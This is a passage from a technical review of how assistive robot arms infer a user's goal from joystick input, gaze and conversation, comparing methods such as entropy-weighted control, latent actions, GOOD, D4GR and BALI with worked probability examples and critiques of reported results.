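They compared three ways of predicting the goal. One used the joystick, and one counted the fixations on each marshmallow. The third used a separate hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, for each goal. Each model learned the order in which people look at the fork, the robot and the marshmallows, and the method predicted the goal whose model best fitted the sequence. The test used 64 successful trials from the 120 unassisted ones. The table converts the reported accuracies into numbers of trials.

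| Method | Correct predictions out of 64 | Median probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 34 | 0.48 |
| Number of fixations | 37 | 0.83 |
| Order of fixations | 43 | 0.99 |
| Order of fixations, tested on new people | 38 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 21 right. Aronson and colleagues also report that the gaze methods identified the goal sooner than the joystick method did. But on people whose data it had not been trained on, the most elaborate method was right in only one more trial than simple counting. It was also overconfident, typically giving the true goal a probability near 1 yet choosing the wrong goal in about a third of trials or more. A robot that raises α with confidence would push hard towards the wrong object in many of those trials.

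Joystick and gaze can each make up for the other's weaknesses. If the two signals are independent once the goal is known, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

new belief ∝ P(push | goal) · P(gaze | goal) · old belief.

Suppose that after her first push the woman glances at the glass, and that she is twice as likely to do so if she wants the water as if she wants anything else. The robot's estimate of the probability that she wants the water rises from 56 to 72 per cent, more than it would after a second push. This calculation treats the push and the glance as independent given her goal, which is only approximately true. If she looks wherever she is steering, the robot counts nearly the same evidence twice.

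Aronson and Admoni tested the combination of joystick and gaze with a real robot arm. Participants steered the arm towards one of two cups in a task that kept them from making the best movement, and the robot inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze or from both. When the robot could infer the goal from gaze early enough, using both led to quicker trials and less joystick input than using the joystick alone. The assistance came earlier only on the axes along which the two cups differed, as their analysis predicts. In many trials, however, the robot never got enough information from gaze to predict the goal. Aronson (2022) reports in his thesis, *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control*, that assistance from gaze alone performed worse than both other conditions.

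Gaze doesn't always improve predictions. Aronson and Admoni cite an analysis of recorded data by Razin and Feigh, who predicted people's tasks more accurately from the robot's motion than from gaze, and found that adding gaze to motion didn't improve accuracy. Gaze seems most useful in the situation Aronson and Admoni describe, where the robot could already act differently for each goal but the joystick input doesn't yet show which goal the person has.

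A user can also select an object by deliberately looking at it. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), operators in a virtual-reality simulation looked at a target and confirmed it, and the robot then grasped and placed the object autonomously. This was much faster than a joystick for coarse placement and lowered the operators' reported workload. For precise placement, the joystick gave smaller errors and more successes.

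### Letting uncertainty divide the control

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use joystick and gaze together and let the robot's uncertainty set its share of control. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −Σ b(g) · log b(g) / log n,

where b(g) is the belief in goal g and n is the number of goals. H is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. In the joystick example it starts at 1, falls to 0.79 after the first push and to 0.60 after the second.

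The robot then plans a few steps ahead and looks for the movement that minimises

H · (distance from the position she commands)² + (1 − H) · Σ b(g) · (distance from g)²,

with a further term for the gripper's orientation. At the start only her command counts. After two pushes, the second part has a weight of 0.40, and the robot starts to move towards the likely goals. There is no threshold at which control suddenly changes hands.

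This method, model predictive control, also lets the designer impose limits on the final movement. Genua and colleagues limit its speed, its height above the table and its distance from obstacles. A rule about moving hot liquid over the person's lap could be another limit, which would address the problem of two safe commands blending into an unsafe one.

Twenty people, with an average age of 22, tested the system. Each used a game controller to pick three items from a bin in a set order while an eye tracker on the monitor followed their gaze. The two baselines also used model predictive control. One weighted its help by the distance to each of several targets. The other left the user in full control until the gripper was near a target that had to be specified in advance.

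| Average per item | Belief and entropy | Distance to several targets | Nearness to a known target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.40 s | 24.70 s | 11.22 s |
| Path of the gripper | 0.47 m | 2.37 m | 0.84 m |
| Joystick input | 19.7 | 108.1 | 49.8 |

The first baseline sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong object because the objects lay close together. The second had the correct target but took more than twice as long as the new system because it began helping so late. The new system took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90 per cent confidence in the target, but it started helping before then.

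The gains are large, but participants rated the new system no better than the second baseline on any question, including how well it understood their intentions. Nobody did the task without assistance for comparison. Genua and colleagues also have not tested the system without gaze, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from gaze.

### One stick for choosing and for handling

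Picking the right object is only part of a task. To drink, the woman also has to grip the glass at a suitable height and tilt it, which takes more kinds of movement than a two-axis joystick can control at once.

Jeon and colleagues let the stick's meaning change as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. They train a program, the decoder, that turns her input z into a movement of the whole arm, a_H = φ(z, s, b), where s is the arm's position and b is the robot's belief about the goal. The decoder learns from demonstrations, in which someone guides the arm by hand, to reproduce those movements from only one or two numbers, called latent actions. While the robot is unsure, left and right might mean "towards the glass" and "towards the mug". Once it is confident about the glass, the same inputs might move the grip from the side of the glass to the rim. Meanwhile, shared autonomy holds the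 gripper near the glass so that an unsteady input doesn't carry it away.

How tightly it holds the gripper there depends on the belief. For a simple model with α = 0.5, Jeon and colleagues show that the gripper keeps getting closer to the wanted object as long as its distance exceeds

(σ_h + (1 − b) · σ_r) / b.

Here b is the belief that she wants that object, σ_h is the largest movement she can command, and σ_r is the distance to the farthest other object. Suppose σ_h is 2 centimetres and σ_r is 40 centimetres. At a belief of 60 per cent, the gripper is guaranteed only to come within 30 centimetres of the object. The guaranteed distance falls to about 7 centimetres at 90 per cent and to 2 centimetres at certainty.

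The same pull can trap a user who changes her mind. If she decides on water after the robot has become confident that she wants the tea, left and right inputs now adjust her grip on the mug, and there may be no input that leads back to the glass. In simulations with two coffee cups, users who changed their minds late could not steer the robot away from the wrong cup. Jeon and colleagues therefore also reward the decoder during training for keeping some input that leads to each goal, which allowed the simulated users to switch.

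Jeon and colleagues tested a combination of shared autonomy and latent actions with 10 Stanford students and a seven-joint arm. The students cut, stabbed and scooped tofu, then made a dessert by stabbing a marshmallow, scooping it through icing and dipping it in rice. The decoder had learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations. Shared autonomy kept the arm closer to the plates, with or without latent actions. Students turned the fork to scoop when they had latent actions, but otherwise kept it in the stabbing position throughout the dessert task. The combination was faster than shared autonomy alone, latent actions alone or direct control. All the students were able-bodied, and Jeon and colleagues expect the intended users to give noisier input.

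### Goals that nobody listed in advance

So far the robot has had a list of possible goals. If the woman wants to push the pill box aside to make room for a plate, but the list contains only "fetch the glass", "fetch the mug" and "fetch the pill box", the robot will treat all her controller input as evidence for one of those three.

Fu and colleagues let the list of possible goals change during the task. They infer the user's goal with a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, reweighting them as evidence arrives and replacing them over time. Each guess, or particle, is a possible goal made up of an action and an object, such as "open (oven)". A large language model proposes the goals from a description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected. After the user opens the oven, for example, the model might propose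 putting food in it.

The program asks for many proposed goals at once and groups those with the same meaning. It stops asking when the estimated chance that another proposal would match an existing group reaches 95 per cent. The estimate is 1 − f/n, where n is the number of proposals and f is the number of groups that contain only one, so 20 proposals with one such group give 95 per cent. The program then drops the goals that appeared only once and uses the sizes of the remaining groups to set its starting beliefs.

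The robot then updates these beliefs by the cosine rule, comparing the user's joystick input with the movement it would make for each goal. If her input points away from all of them, the robot leaves her in full control and the language model proposes new goals. Otherwise the robot helps only when its belief in one goal exceeds 80 per cent, and even then α is only 0.1, so she can always override it. The language model also writes the code for each movement and improves it using recordings of her doing the task herself.

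Twelve people from a university campus (average age 22) compared the system with direct control and with two systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. CASPER (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to infer the goal from the joystick movements so far. Once the user confirms the goal, the robot completes that step by itself. SAPS (2026) blends the joystick input with the output of a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In this study, participants told SAPS their goal aloud.

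On tasks for which the systems had prepared skills or training, Fu and colleagues' system succeeded more often and took less time than CASPER and SAPS. It also inferred the goal more accurately than CASPER. On unfamiliar tasks, participants had to steer the arm through the whole first attempt because the robot had no relevant skill. By the third attempt, all participants succeeded within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67 per cent using SAPS. Eleven of the 12 participants liked Fu and colleagues' system best, and the other preferred direct control.

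The new system was about as successful and as fast as direct control, but people spent less time working the joystick. For someone who tires quickly, that may matter more than speed. The comparison with CASPER and SAPS needs some caution because Fu and colleagues ran both systems themselves. They also put printed markers on the objects, which objects at home don't have, so that recognition errors wouldn't affect the results.

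### When the user responds to the robot

The likelihood assumes that the user pushes the stick towards her goal, but once the arm starts to help, she also pushes to correct it. Suppose that after two pushes the robot gives the glass a probability of 68 per cent and moves the arm slightly too far to the left. She corrects this by nudging the stick to the right, at a right angle to her earlier pushes. Under the cosine rule, this correction counts as evidence that she now wants the mug, so the probability of the glass falls to 18 per cent and that of the mug rises to 79 per cent.

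A better likelihood would include what the robot was doing when she acted, as Fisac and colleagues' formula does. The robot must also avoid treating its own movements as evidence of her goal. Aronson and Admoni describe a standard method that counts only the user's inputs, because the robot moves the arm too. If the arm's motion also counted, the robot's assistance towards the mug would raise its estimated probability that she wanted the mug. Genua and colleagues describe their motion signal in one place as the operator's directional input and in others as the robot's motion, but only the operator's input would avoid this feedback loop.

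A lack of joystick input is also ambiguous. The user may have let go because the robot is doing what she wants or because her hand is tired. The inference in HARMONIC leaves the belief about the user's goal unchanged when the joystick is still.

Gaze has a similar problem, because people look at a robot when it does something unexpected. In Aronson and Admoni's study, such feedback loops made performance arbitrarily bad in some trials. People also change where and how they direct their gaze once they know it has an effect. In *ASHA* (2022), users directed a robot arm towards bottles on a shelf with their eyes, and five of them described exaggerating their gaze to correct the arm, which a model trained on natural gaze would not account for.

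Users in Fu and colleagues' study complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Farhadi and colleagues warn that frequent overrides without clear justification can increase frustration and erode trust. According to *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), earlier studies found that users had mixed preferences between assisted systems and those that gave them more control, even though assistance made them more efficient.

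Even when the robot has inferred the right goal, the user may not know it. If a glass and a mug lie in nearly the same direction, an arm taking the shortest path to the glass could be heading for either, so the user keeps steering in case the robot has misunderstood. *Visualization of Intended Assistance* studied an augmented-reality display of the robot's intended assistance, and Hoegerman's robot also displayed what it had inferred. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legible Shared Autonomy* that a display requires extra equipment and divides the user's attention.

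Liu and colleagues make the movement itself show the robot's belief. For each possible movement a towards the likeliest goal g, the robot calculates a legibility score:

L(a) = log P(a | g) − log P(a | g′),

where g′ is the other goal that would best explain the movement. The probabilities come from the same noisily rational model that the robot uses to interpret the user, now applied to its own movement. It picks the movement that maximises λ · L(a) plus a score for progress towards the goal. With λ = 0 this is ordinary assistance. With a larger λ, the arm would swing out to the side of the glass that is farther from the mug, so that she can see early where it is going.

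In a two-dimensional simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |

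With two goals, 54 per cent is little better than guessing. On average, participants rated collaboration about the same at medium and high legibility, and some found the most legible movement too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a six-joint arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible movement cut their joystick input by 27 per cent and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Trials took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9 because the arm no longer took the shortest path. These results support the idea that people keep steering partly because they can't tell whether the robot has identified their goal.

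This system's way of dividing control carries some risk. While the user is steering, her command has a weight of at most 60 per cent, even if the robot is very unsure. That weight can fall to 20 per cent as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. If she lets go, the robot takes over completely, however unsure it is. This suits a user who lets go because she is satisfied, but not one whose hand has slipped.

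Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they acknowledge that legible, forceful assistance could make such an error harder to overcome. Suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the woman wants the tea, and the gripper has nearly reached the mug. If her command and the robot's have the same top speed, pushing directly away at full speed would only slow the arm to 60 per cent of that speed, and it would keep moving towards the mug until her pushes changed the robot's belief.

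## Inferring the momentary goal from conversation

The woman at the table needs four joystick pushes to make the robot 80 per cent confident that she wants the water rather than the tea. She could tell it immediately by saying "the water, please", but people often ask less directly. If she says "I need something to take these with" while looking at her tablets, she expects the robot to work out what she wants.

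To use a sentence as evidence, the robot needs to know how likely the person would be to say it under each goal. It could calculate this likelihood for a push of the stick from the angle of the push, but no comparable formula exists for sentences, so recent systems get the likelihood from a large language model.

### A language model in the user's place

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). The program keeps a list of possible goals in plain words, such as "fetch the glass of water". Each time the user speaks, it tells a language model to role-play a person with each goal in turn. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the program can calculate how probable the user's sentence was in each role. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for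 each goal.

Suppose she says "I'm thirsty". The model might give that sentence a probability of 60 in a million when it simulates someone who wants the water, 30 in a million for the tea and 10 in a million for the pill box. If the three goals started out equally likely, their probabilities become 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The sentence's probabilities are tiny because she could have said many other things, but only their ratios affect the result.

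If she says "the sun is in my eyes" instead, none of the three goals explains it. GOOD therefore includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without any stated goal. If the sentence has a probability of 1 in a million under each listed goal and 20 in a million under the unspecified one, the program gives the unspecified goal a probability of 87 per cent. Whenever the unspecified goal is the most likely, the program asks the language model to propose new goals, perhaps "lower the blind", and repeats the calculation. It also drops goals that have been the least likely for several rounds, and those that the model classes as irrelevant or unsafe. Fu and colleagues' joystick system does something similar when the user steers away from everything on its list.

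Ma and colleagues first tested the inference on its own, using multiple-choice questions with five answers each. A language model rephrased every answer in four ways, which made 20 candidate goals per question. The program had to match the original wording of the correct answer to one of that answer's four rephrasings. It succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time with a small version of Llama 3, or 93.2 per cent when the list also included the unspecified goal. A larger version did worse, at 88.3 and 86.4 per cent. The right goal was always on the list, so these scores don't show how often the program would generate it unprompted.

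They then tested the whole system with simulated users, ten in a text-based grocery shop and five in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. One comparison version kept no list of goals and decided what to do directly from the whole conversation. Human raters found no significant difference between this version and GOOD in either setting, although a language model rated GOOD higher in the grocery shop. Another version kept the list but asked the model which goal was most likely, and it did significantly worse than GOOD. Role-play therefore seemed a good way to weigh goals, but there was little evidence that tracking them worked better than giving the model the whole conversation.

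### Goals that change during the conversation

In the original assistance game, the human's objective θ stays fixed, and the designer usually has to specify its possible values in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces θ with a set of goals that can change at any moment, and the robot doesn't know how many there are. The reward is the number of current goals that the situation satisfies. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients" and narrows this to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12". When the assistant asks about other considerations, she adds "don't buy dairy". An item stops being a goal once it is in the basket.

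This way of counting treats "don't buy dairy" as one goal among several. A basket that meets the other five goals but contains dairy still scores five out of six, even though it is unsuitable for someone with a dairy allergy. A robot that listed "keep the tea away from my lap" alongside "bring me the tea" and "be quick" would have the same problem, so a standing safety objective should be a constraint.

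The later paper also changes how GOOD ranks goals. The program now takes two candidate lists of goals at a time and asks a language model which better fits what the user has said. This requires only the model's answer, whereas role-play requires the probabilities of individual words, for which Ma and colleagues had to use open models. A clear win adds 2 to the winner's wins and 2 to the loser's losses. If the model finds both lists likely, each gets 1 win, and if it finds both unlikely, each gets 1 loss. The program then estimates how often a list would win:

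estimated win rate = (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

The robot can act on a list if this estimate is at least 85 per cent and its variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins without a loss are enough, since they give an estimate of 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. A list with one clear loss needs eight clear wins.

A list's win rate measures how often it beats the other lists, not how likely the user is to want it. Unlike the probabilities in the joystick calculations, the win rates of different lists don't add up to 1. The variance also shrinks with every comparison, even if the user has said nothing new. The robot can become more certain just by consulting the model more often, much as it would if it counted a joystick held still as 15 separate pushes.

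The first tests of this version used ten simulated shoppers, who wanted ingredients for a cake or a dinner, and four simulated users of a household robot, who wanted breakfast or help arranging a desk. The comparison system again received the full conversation but no list of goals. The table shows average ratings, as a percentage of the maximum, for runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

| | No list of goals | GOOD with comparisons | GOOD with a simple prompt |
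|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, rated by people | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| Groceries, rated by a language model | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Household robot, rated by people | 44 | 63 | 62 |
| Household robot, rated by a language model | 29 | 76 | 48 |

This time, people also rated GOOD higher. In the household tests, the system without a list often kept talking, repeated unhelpful actions and sometimes got stuck. It is less clear whether the comparisons are worth the trouble. In the same tests, the language model rated them 28 points above a simple prompt, but people rated them less than 2 points above. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the two kinds of rating there, but it comes from only the three pairs of averages in the table.

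GOOD was also slower. A household run took about 14 minutes with comparisons and 4 minutes without a list of goals. When an action failed, the program reset the simulated home and replayed the earlier steps, which a real robot arm can't do after knocking over a mug.

A later revision of the paper extends the household tests to ten users and adds programming. Ten simulated users ask for a Python function, some with preferences such as descriptive variable names or a comment on every line. Another five want the assistant to fix a bug in existing code, and these users also differ in how they talk. One usually answers in under 15 words and, when asked several questions at once, answers only the first. Another will answer questions only before the work starts. These habits matter for assistive robots because speaking takes some users great effort. GOOD generally needed more rounds of conversation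 than the systems without goal lists, which added to its time and cost.

### When the user doesn't talk like the simulation

In all of these tests of GOOD, a language model wrote both the assistant's questions and the user's answers, and people only rated the results. The simulated user had a written profile of its preferences, instructions to answer in one sentence and not reveal those preferences too quickly, and a set phrase for saying it was satisfied. A real user may not have decided what she wants, may change her mind halfway through an answer, or may say "that one" and nod.

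Role-play has a similar weakness as a way of calculating likelihoods, because the model plays a typical speaker. Suppose the woman at the table calls every drink a "cuppa", and the model treats this word as 50 times more likely to come from someone who wants tea than from someone who wants water or pills. Even if one push of the joystick has already made water the most likely goal, the robot raises the probability of tea to 97 per cent once it hears "cuppa". She would need nine more pushes like the first to make water the most likely goal again.

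Simulated users can also make test results unreliable. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) suggests changes that might keep its simulated users closer to their goals and stop them from ending conversations too early. A system could look efficient only because the simulated user gave up asking. Newer models probably follow their instructions better, but a model used as both the user and the system may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a real person's.

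### Asking about what the user just did

In GOOD, all the evidence comes from the conversation. A robot that can also watch its user may instead need language to check what it has seen. Idrees, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback*, designed D4GR (Dialogue for Goal Recognition) to do this. The system is meant for people with cognitive impairments such as dementia, who may skip a step or drift from one task into another. The robot doesn't handle objects, but uses sensors to follow what the user is doing and speaks when it has a reason to.

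D4GR represents each task as a hierarchy of smaller tasks, down to single actions. Making tea, for instance, includes turning on the tap. Because the sensors can be wrong, D4GR keeps a probabilistic estimate of the user's goal, her latest action and the state of the room. At each step it can wait or ask whether she has just done the action it rates most likely. If she says no, it can tell her what to do next.

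D4GR models the choice of when to ask as a partially observable Markov decision process, the type of planning problem that also came up in assistance games. The program searches up to 19 steps ahead. A question earns 5 points if the user is making a mistake, and loses 5 points if she is doing the right thing or the question is about the wrong action. D4GR therefore uses questions partly to catch errors, not only to identify the goal.

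The program assumes that people answer correctly 99 per cent of the time, so an answer can easily outweigh a sensor. For example, if the robot starts with a 50 per cent belief that the woman has opened the pill box, and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time detects that she has, the belief rises to 80 per cent. If she confirms this, it rises to 99.7 per cent, and if she denies it, it falls to 4 per cent. But if her answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, her denial should lower it only to 50 per cent. For someone with dementia, 99 per cent is probably far too high.

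Idrees and colleagues ran 880 simulated trials in which a user did kitchen tasks or stacked lettered blocks to form words. With the least reliable sensors, D4GR was about 1 per cent more accurate at recognising the goal than a method that only watched the user, and 2 to 4 per cent more accurate at recognising the user's actions. D4GR asked a question at just under a third of the steps. A version that asked the correct question at every step was a further 3 per cent more accurate for goals and 7 per cent for actions.

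A question every three steps is a lot for someone with a limited attention span, especially for a 1 per cent gain. When the simulated user switched between several goals and the sensors were unreliable, D4GR did slightly worse than watching without asking questions, because it was more likely to ask about irrelevant actions. It also took 11 to 29 seconds per step, depending on the task and the sensors. Idrees and colleagues accept this delay because they designed the system for activities that aren't urgent.

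### A request and the actions that follow it

D4GR needs a list of all possible tasks in advance, and GOOD doesn't use the user's actions as evidence. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), which infers goals from both words and actions without a fixed list of goals. In BALI, a person and a robot take turns preparing a meal. The person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit. The request and the ingredients each fit many dishes, but together they point to fruit oatmeal or a parfait.

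At each turn, a language model summarises the request and the actions so far in one sentence. It then updates a list of likely dishes and scores how well each one fits. To choose its own action, the robot considers several possible sequences of turns. For every action in a sequence, it adds up how strongly the likely goals and the person's preferences favour it:

S(a) = Σ w_g · F_g(a) + Σ w_l · F_l(a).

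F_g(a) scores how useful action a is for goal g, and F_l(a) scores how well it fits preference l. In the open-ended version, a language model supplies both scores. The weights w_g and w_l determine how much each goal and preference counts. The robot picks the action sequence with the highest total, carries out its first action, and plans again after the person's next turn.

Cutting up fruit scores well for both oatmeal and a parfait, so the robot can do it without knowing which the person wants.

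### When to interrupt

Eventually the two dishes require different actions, and the robot may have to ask. Ghose and colleagues assign a cost to each interruption. It is highest just after a question and then falls in a straight line to a minimum. At time t after the last question, it is

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · t / T,

until t reaches T, after which it stays at C_min. The robot asks a question if

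H > C(t) · log n,

where H is the entropy of its belief and n is the number of plausible goals. Dividing both sides by log n turns H into the scaled entropy that Genua and colleagues use.

Suppose the penalty for interrupting starts at 1 and falls to 0.4 over ten turns. With a scaled entropy of 0.79, as after the first push in the joystick example, the robot can ask again on the fourth turn after its last question. With 0.60, as after the second push, it has to wait until the seventh.

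When scaled entropy is below 0.4, the robot never asks, however long it has been silent. For example, it doesn't ask if it gives the water 88 per cent, the tea 10 and the pill box 2, because the scaled entropy is then 0.38. Entropy measures how uncertain the robot is but not how serious a mistake would be. A one-in-ten chance of bringing the wrong drink may be acceptable if both are cold, but not if the robot is about to carry something that could scald her. Entropy also includes uncertainty that doesn't yet matter, as when two goals require the same next movement.

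In Ghose and colleagues' system, the robot asks a question when its total uncertainty outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. They describe the rule as weighing that burden against the information expected from the answer. But a question may remove only a small part of the uncertainty, so the robot can interrupt the user and learn very little.

### What a question is worth

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the belief now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

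gain = H − Σ P(answer) · H(belief after the answer).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, which it does when both answers are equally likely and the person always answers correctly.

After the first push, the robot's beliefs were about 0.56 for the water, 0.38 for the tea and 0.06 for the pill box. Their entropy, calculated from the unrounded values, is 1.25 bits. Suppose the robot asks "Is it the hot drink?" She says yes with probability 0.38, and then no uncertainty remains. If she says no, the water has a probability of 0.90 and the pill box 0.10, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.62 × 0.47, or 0.29 bits, so the question yields 0.96 bits of information on average.

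The second column of the table gives the corresponding result for three questions. The third gives the probability that the robot would fetch the wrong object if it asked the question and then chose the most likely object. Without asking, that probability is 44 per cent. The last column uses a shortcut from BALI that treats all answers to a question as equally likely.

| Question | Gain in bits | Chance of fetching the wrong object | Gain in bits with BALI's shortcut |
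|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it the water?" | 0.99 | 6% | 0.95 |
| "Is it the hot drink?" | 0.96 | 6% | 1.01 |
| "Is it the pill box?" | 0.34 | 38% | 0.76 |

Asking about the pill box is a poor choice because the robot is already fairly sure of the answer. The shortcut gives the unlikely "yes" as much weight as the likely "no", which more than doubles the question's apparent value. It also assigns slightly more than 1 bit to the question about the hot drink, although a yes-or-no question can provide at most 1 bit. The error would be small if the robot only considered questions that split the goals about evenly.

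Asking about the water yields slightly more information than asking about the hot drink, but the hot drink question may be better for her. It settles whether the robot is about to carry hot liquid, whereas a "no" to the water would leave an 86 per cent probability that she wants the tea.

A robot can also ask an open question, such as "Which one would you like?" A clear reply would provide the full 1.25 bits, but the person would have to find and say the words, whereas they could answer a yes-or-no question by nodding or shaking their head.

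### BALI in the simulated kitchen

To test BALI, Ghose and colleagues had a language model propose 50 food preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and matched them by hand to 30 recipes. Each simulated person stated two preferences and then made a recipe that fitted both. There were 967 such pairs, and the recipes averaged about 23 steps. In the open-ended runs, the robot did not have the set of recipes. Any step beyond those the recipe needed counted as a mistake.

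| | Mistakes per run | Top guess correct | Correct goal among top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Person's actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

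BALI asked an average of 1.94 questions per run. Without questions, its top guess was right only slightly more often than GOOD's, but it made just over a third as many mistakes. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from how it chose its actions. The right recipe was nearly always among its top three guesses, and BALI could pick steps that suited several likely recipes.

GOOD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Ghose and colleagues used the role-playing version. That version chose each action based only on the goal it ranked most likely, without planning ahead or considering the person's earlier actions. The results are good evidence for planning and for watching what people do, but not much evidence on whether role-play is a good way to interpret words.

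Questions clearly helped BALI identify the recipe. Their effect on mistakes is harder to isolate because Ghose and colleagues don't state which model they used for the run without questions. If it was the smaller model, questions prevented 0.8 mistakes per run, and the larger one prevented about one more.

BALI made fewer mistakes when it knew the 30 possible recipes, 1.92 without asking questions and 1.64 when it could ask them. When it also had a bank of different ways to make each recipe, mistakes fell to 0.12 without questions and to zero with them, and the robot needed only 1.23 questions per run. A user's table may be closer to this case than to the open-ended one, since it holds only a few objects and she probably does much the same things with them every day.

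### An accuracy figure that doesn't fit

The open-ended results are inconsistent. With questions, BALI reportedly made its last incorrect guess, on average, 6 to 7 per cent of the way through the interaction. Every later guess must have been correct, so its top guess should have been right at least 93 per cent of the time, but the reported accuracy is 78.9 per cent.

Averaging over runs can't explain the gap, because the same limit applies to each run. Differences in recipe length are too small to explain it. The figures do agree for the run with known recipes, questions and the bank of methods, where the last incorrect guess came at 9.3 per cent and the accuracy was 95.0 per cent.

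Ghose and colleagues may have measured the timing differently in the open-ended runs, or left out runs in which the guess never settled, but the paper's main text gives no explanation. Until someone resolves this, the claim that BALI settles on the right goal almost immediately is doubtful. The number of mistakes is a safer basis for comparison because it is a count of what the robot did and doesn't depend on how anyone scored its guesses.

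### From the simulation to a real kitchen

The simulated people never made a mistake or changed their goal. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI with a real robot arm, but only in three trials, with members of their research group who had not worked on the project. Participants said aloud what they were doing so that the robot didn't have to recognise their actions by sight. For safety, the appliances had no heat or blades, and coloured beads stood in for liquids.

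In one trial, a participant asked for "something quick" and started on a smoothie. The robot correctly favoured fruit-based recipes, but it began blending when it should still have been fetching ingredients. In another, a participant asked for "something healthy" and took out vegetables that would have suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. They chose the bowl, and the robot helped make a salad, though the participant thought it made a mistake by pouring oil into the bowl.

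Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics card, even with the small model and planning only two steps ahead. That may be tolerable between the steps of a recipe, but a robot that shares control of an arm has to respond many times a second. On a wheelchair-mounted arm, a system like BALI could suggest likely goals between movements and leave the movements to the joystick inference.

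### Vague, mistaken and difficult answers

A vague remark is still useful if the robot doesn't infer more from it than it supports. Suppose that after her first push the woman says "something to drink", which she would be equally likely to say if she wanted the water or the tea, and very unlikely to say if she wanted the pill box. The robot then assigns about 60 per cent probability to the water, 40 per cent to the tea and almost none to the pill box. It still needs more joystick input or the answer to a question to choose between the drinks.

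A vague answer causes more trouble if the program expects only yes or no. D4GR looks for keywords, counting "no", "nope", "other" and "not" as negative and "yes", "yeah", "sure" and "yup" as positive, so "I'm not sure" contains a word from each list. The program should leave the belief roughly unchanged after such an answer and perhaps ask an easier question.

Answers can also be wrong, because the user misunderstood the question or the robot misheard her, and this makes questions less informative. If one answer in ten is wrong, "Is it the hot drink?" yields 0.50 bits instead of 0.96, and if one in five is wrong, it yields 0.26. A robot that doesn't account for these errors will ask too often and trust the answers too much.

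The greatest danger is treating an answer as certain. Suppose the woman wants the tea, but the robot mishears her reply to that question as "no". If the robot reduces the probability of the tea to zero, later pushes towards the mug can never raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by each new likelihood. If the robot allows for one wrong answer in ten, the tea still has a probability of 6 per cent, and her later pushes can correct the error.

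Mishearing is a particular concern for assistive robots because some conditions that limit arm movement, such as cerebral palsy and motor neurone disease, can also make speech slow or hard to understand. The papers on GOOD, D4GR and BALI report no tests with people who have impaired speech. GOOD takes text as input, so it would depend on a speech recogniser. A garbled transcript might be about equally improbable under every listed goal, and the unspecified goal could then be rated the most probable. The program would then generate new goals when it should have asked the person to repeat what they said.

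BALI's interruption cost would also need to change, because it depends only on the time since the last question. For someone who speaks with difficulty, the effort of answering may matter more than the interruption. The robot could assign a higher cost to questions that require a sentence than to yes-or-no questions. With many possible goals, though, it would have to ask more questions if the answers are only yes or no. Identifying one of 30 equally likely recipes takes at least five such questions in some cases, even if every answer is correct.

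The robot could also let her answer with the joystick, by asking her to push it left for the water, forward for the tea or right for the pill box. A single push would give the robot as much information as a spoken reply. But the same push normally moves the arm, so the robot has to stop first and make clear that it is waiting for an answer. Otherwise it may take her choice of water as an instruction to move the arm left.

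## Learning standing safety objectives from behaviour

A robot can learn what the woman at the table never wants by looking at what she gives up to avoid it. In the detour example, she took the long way round to carry hot tea to the stand beside her wheelchair. If she knew about the shorter route and could have steered along it, something about it was probably unacceptable to her.

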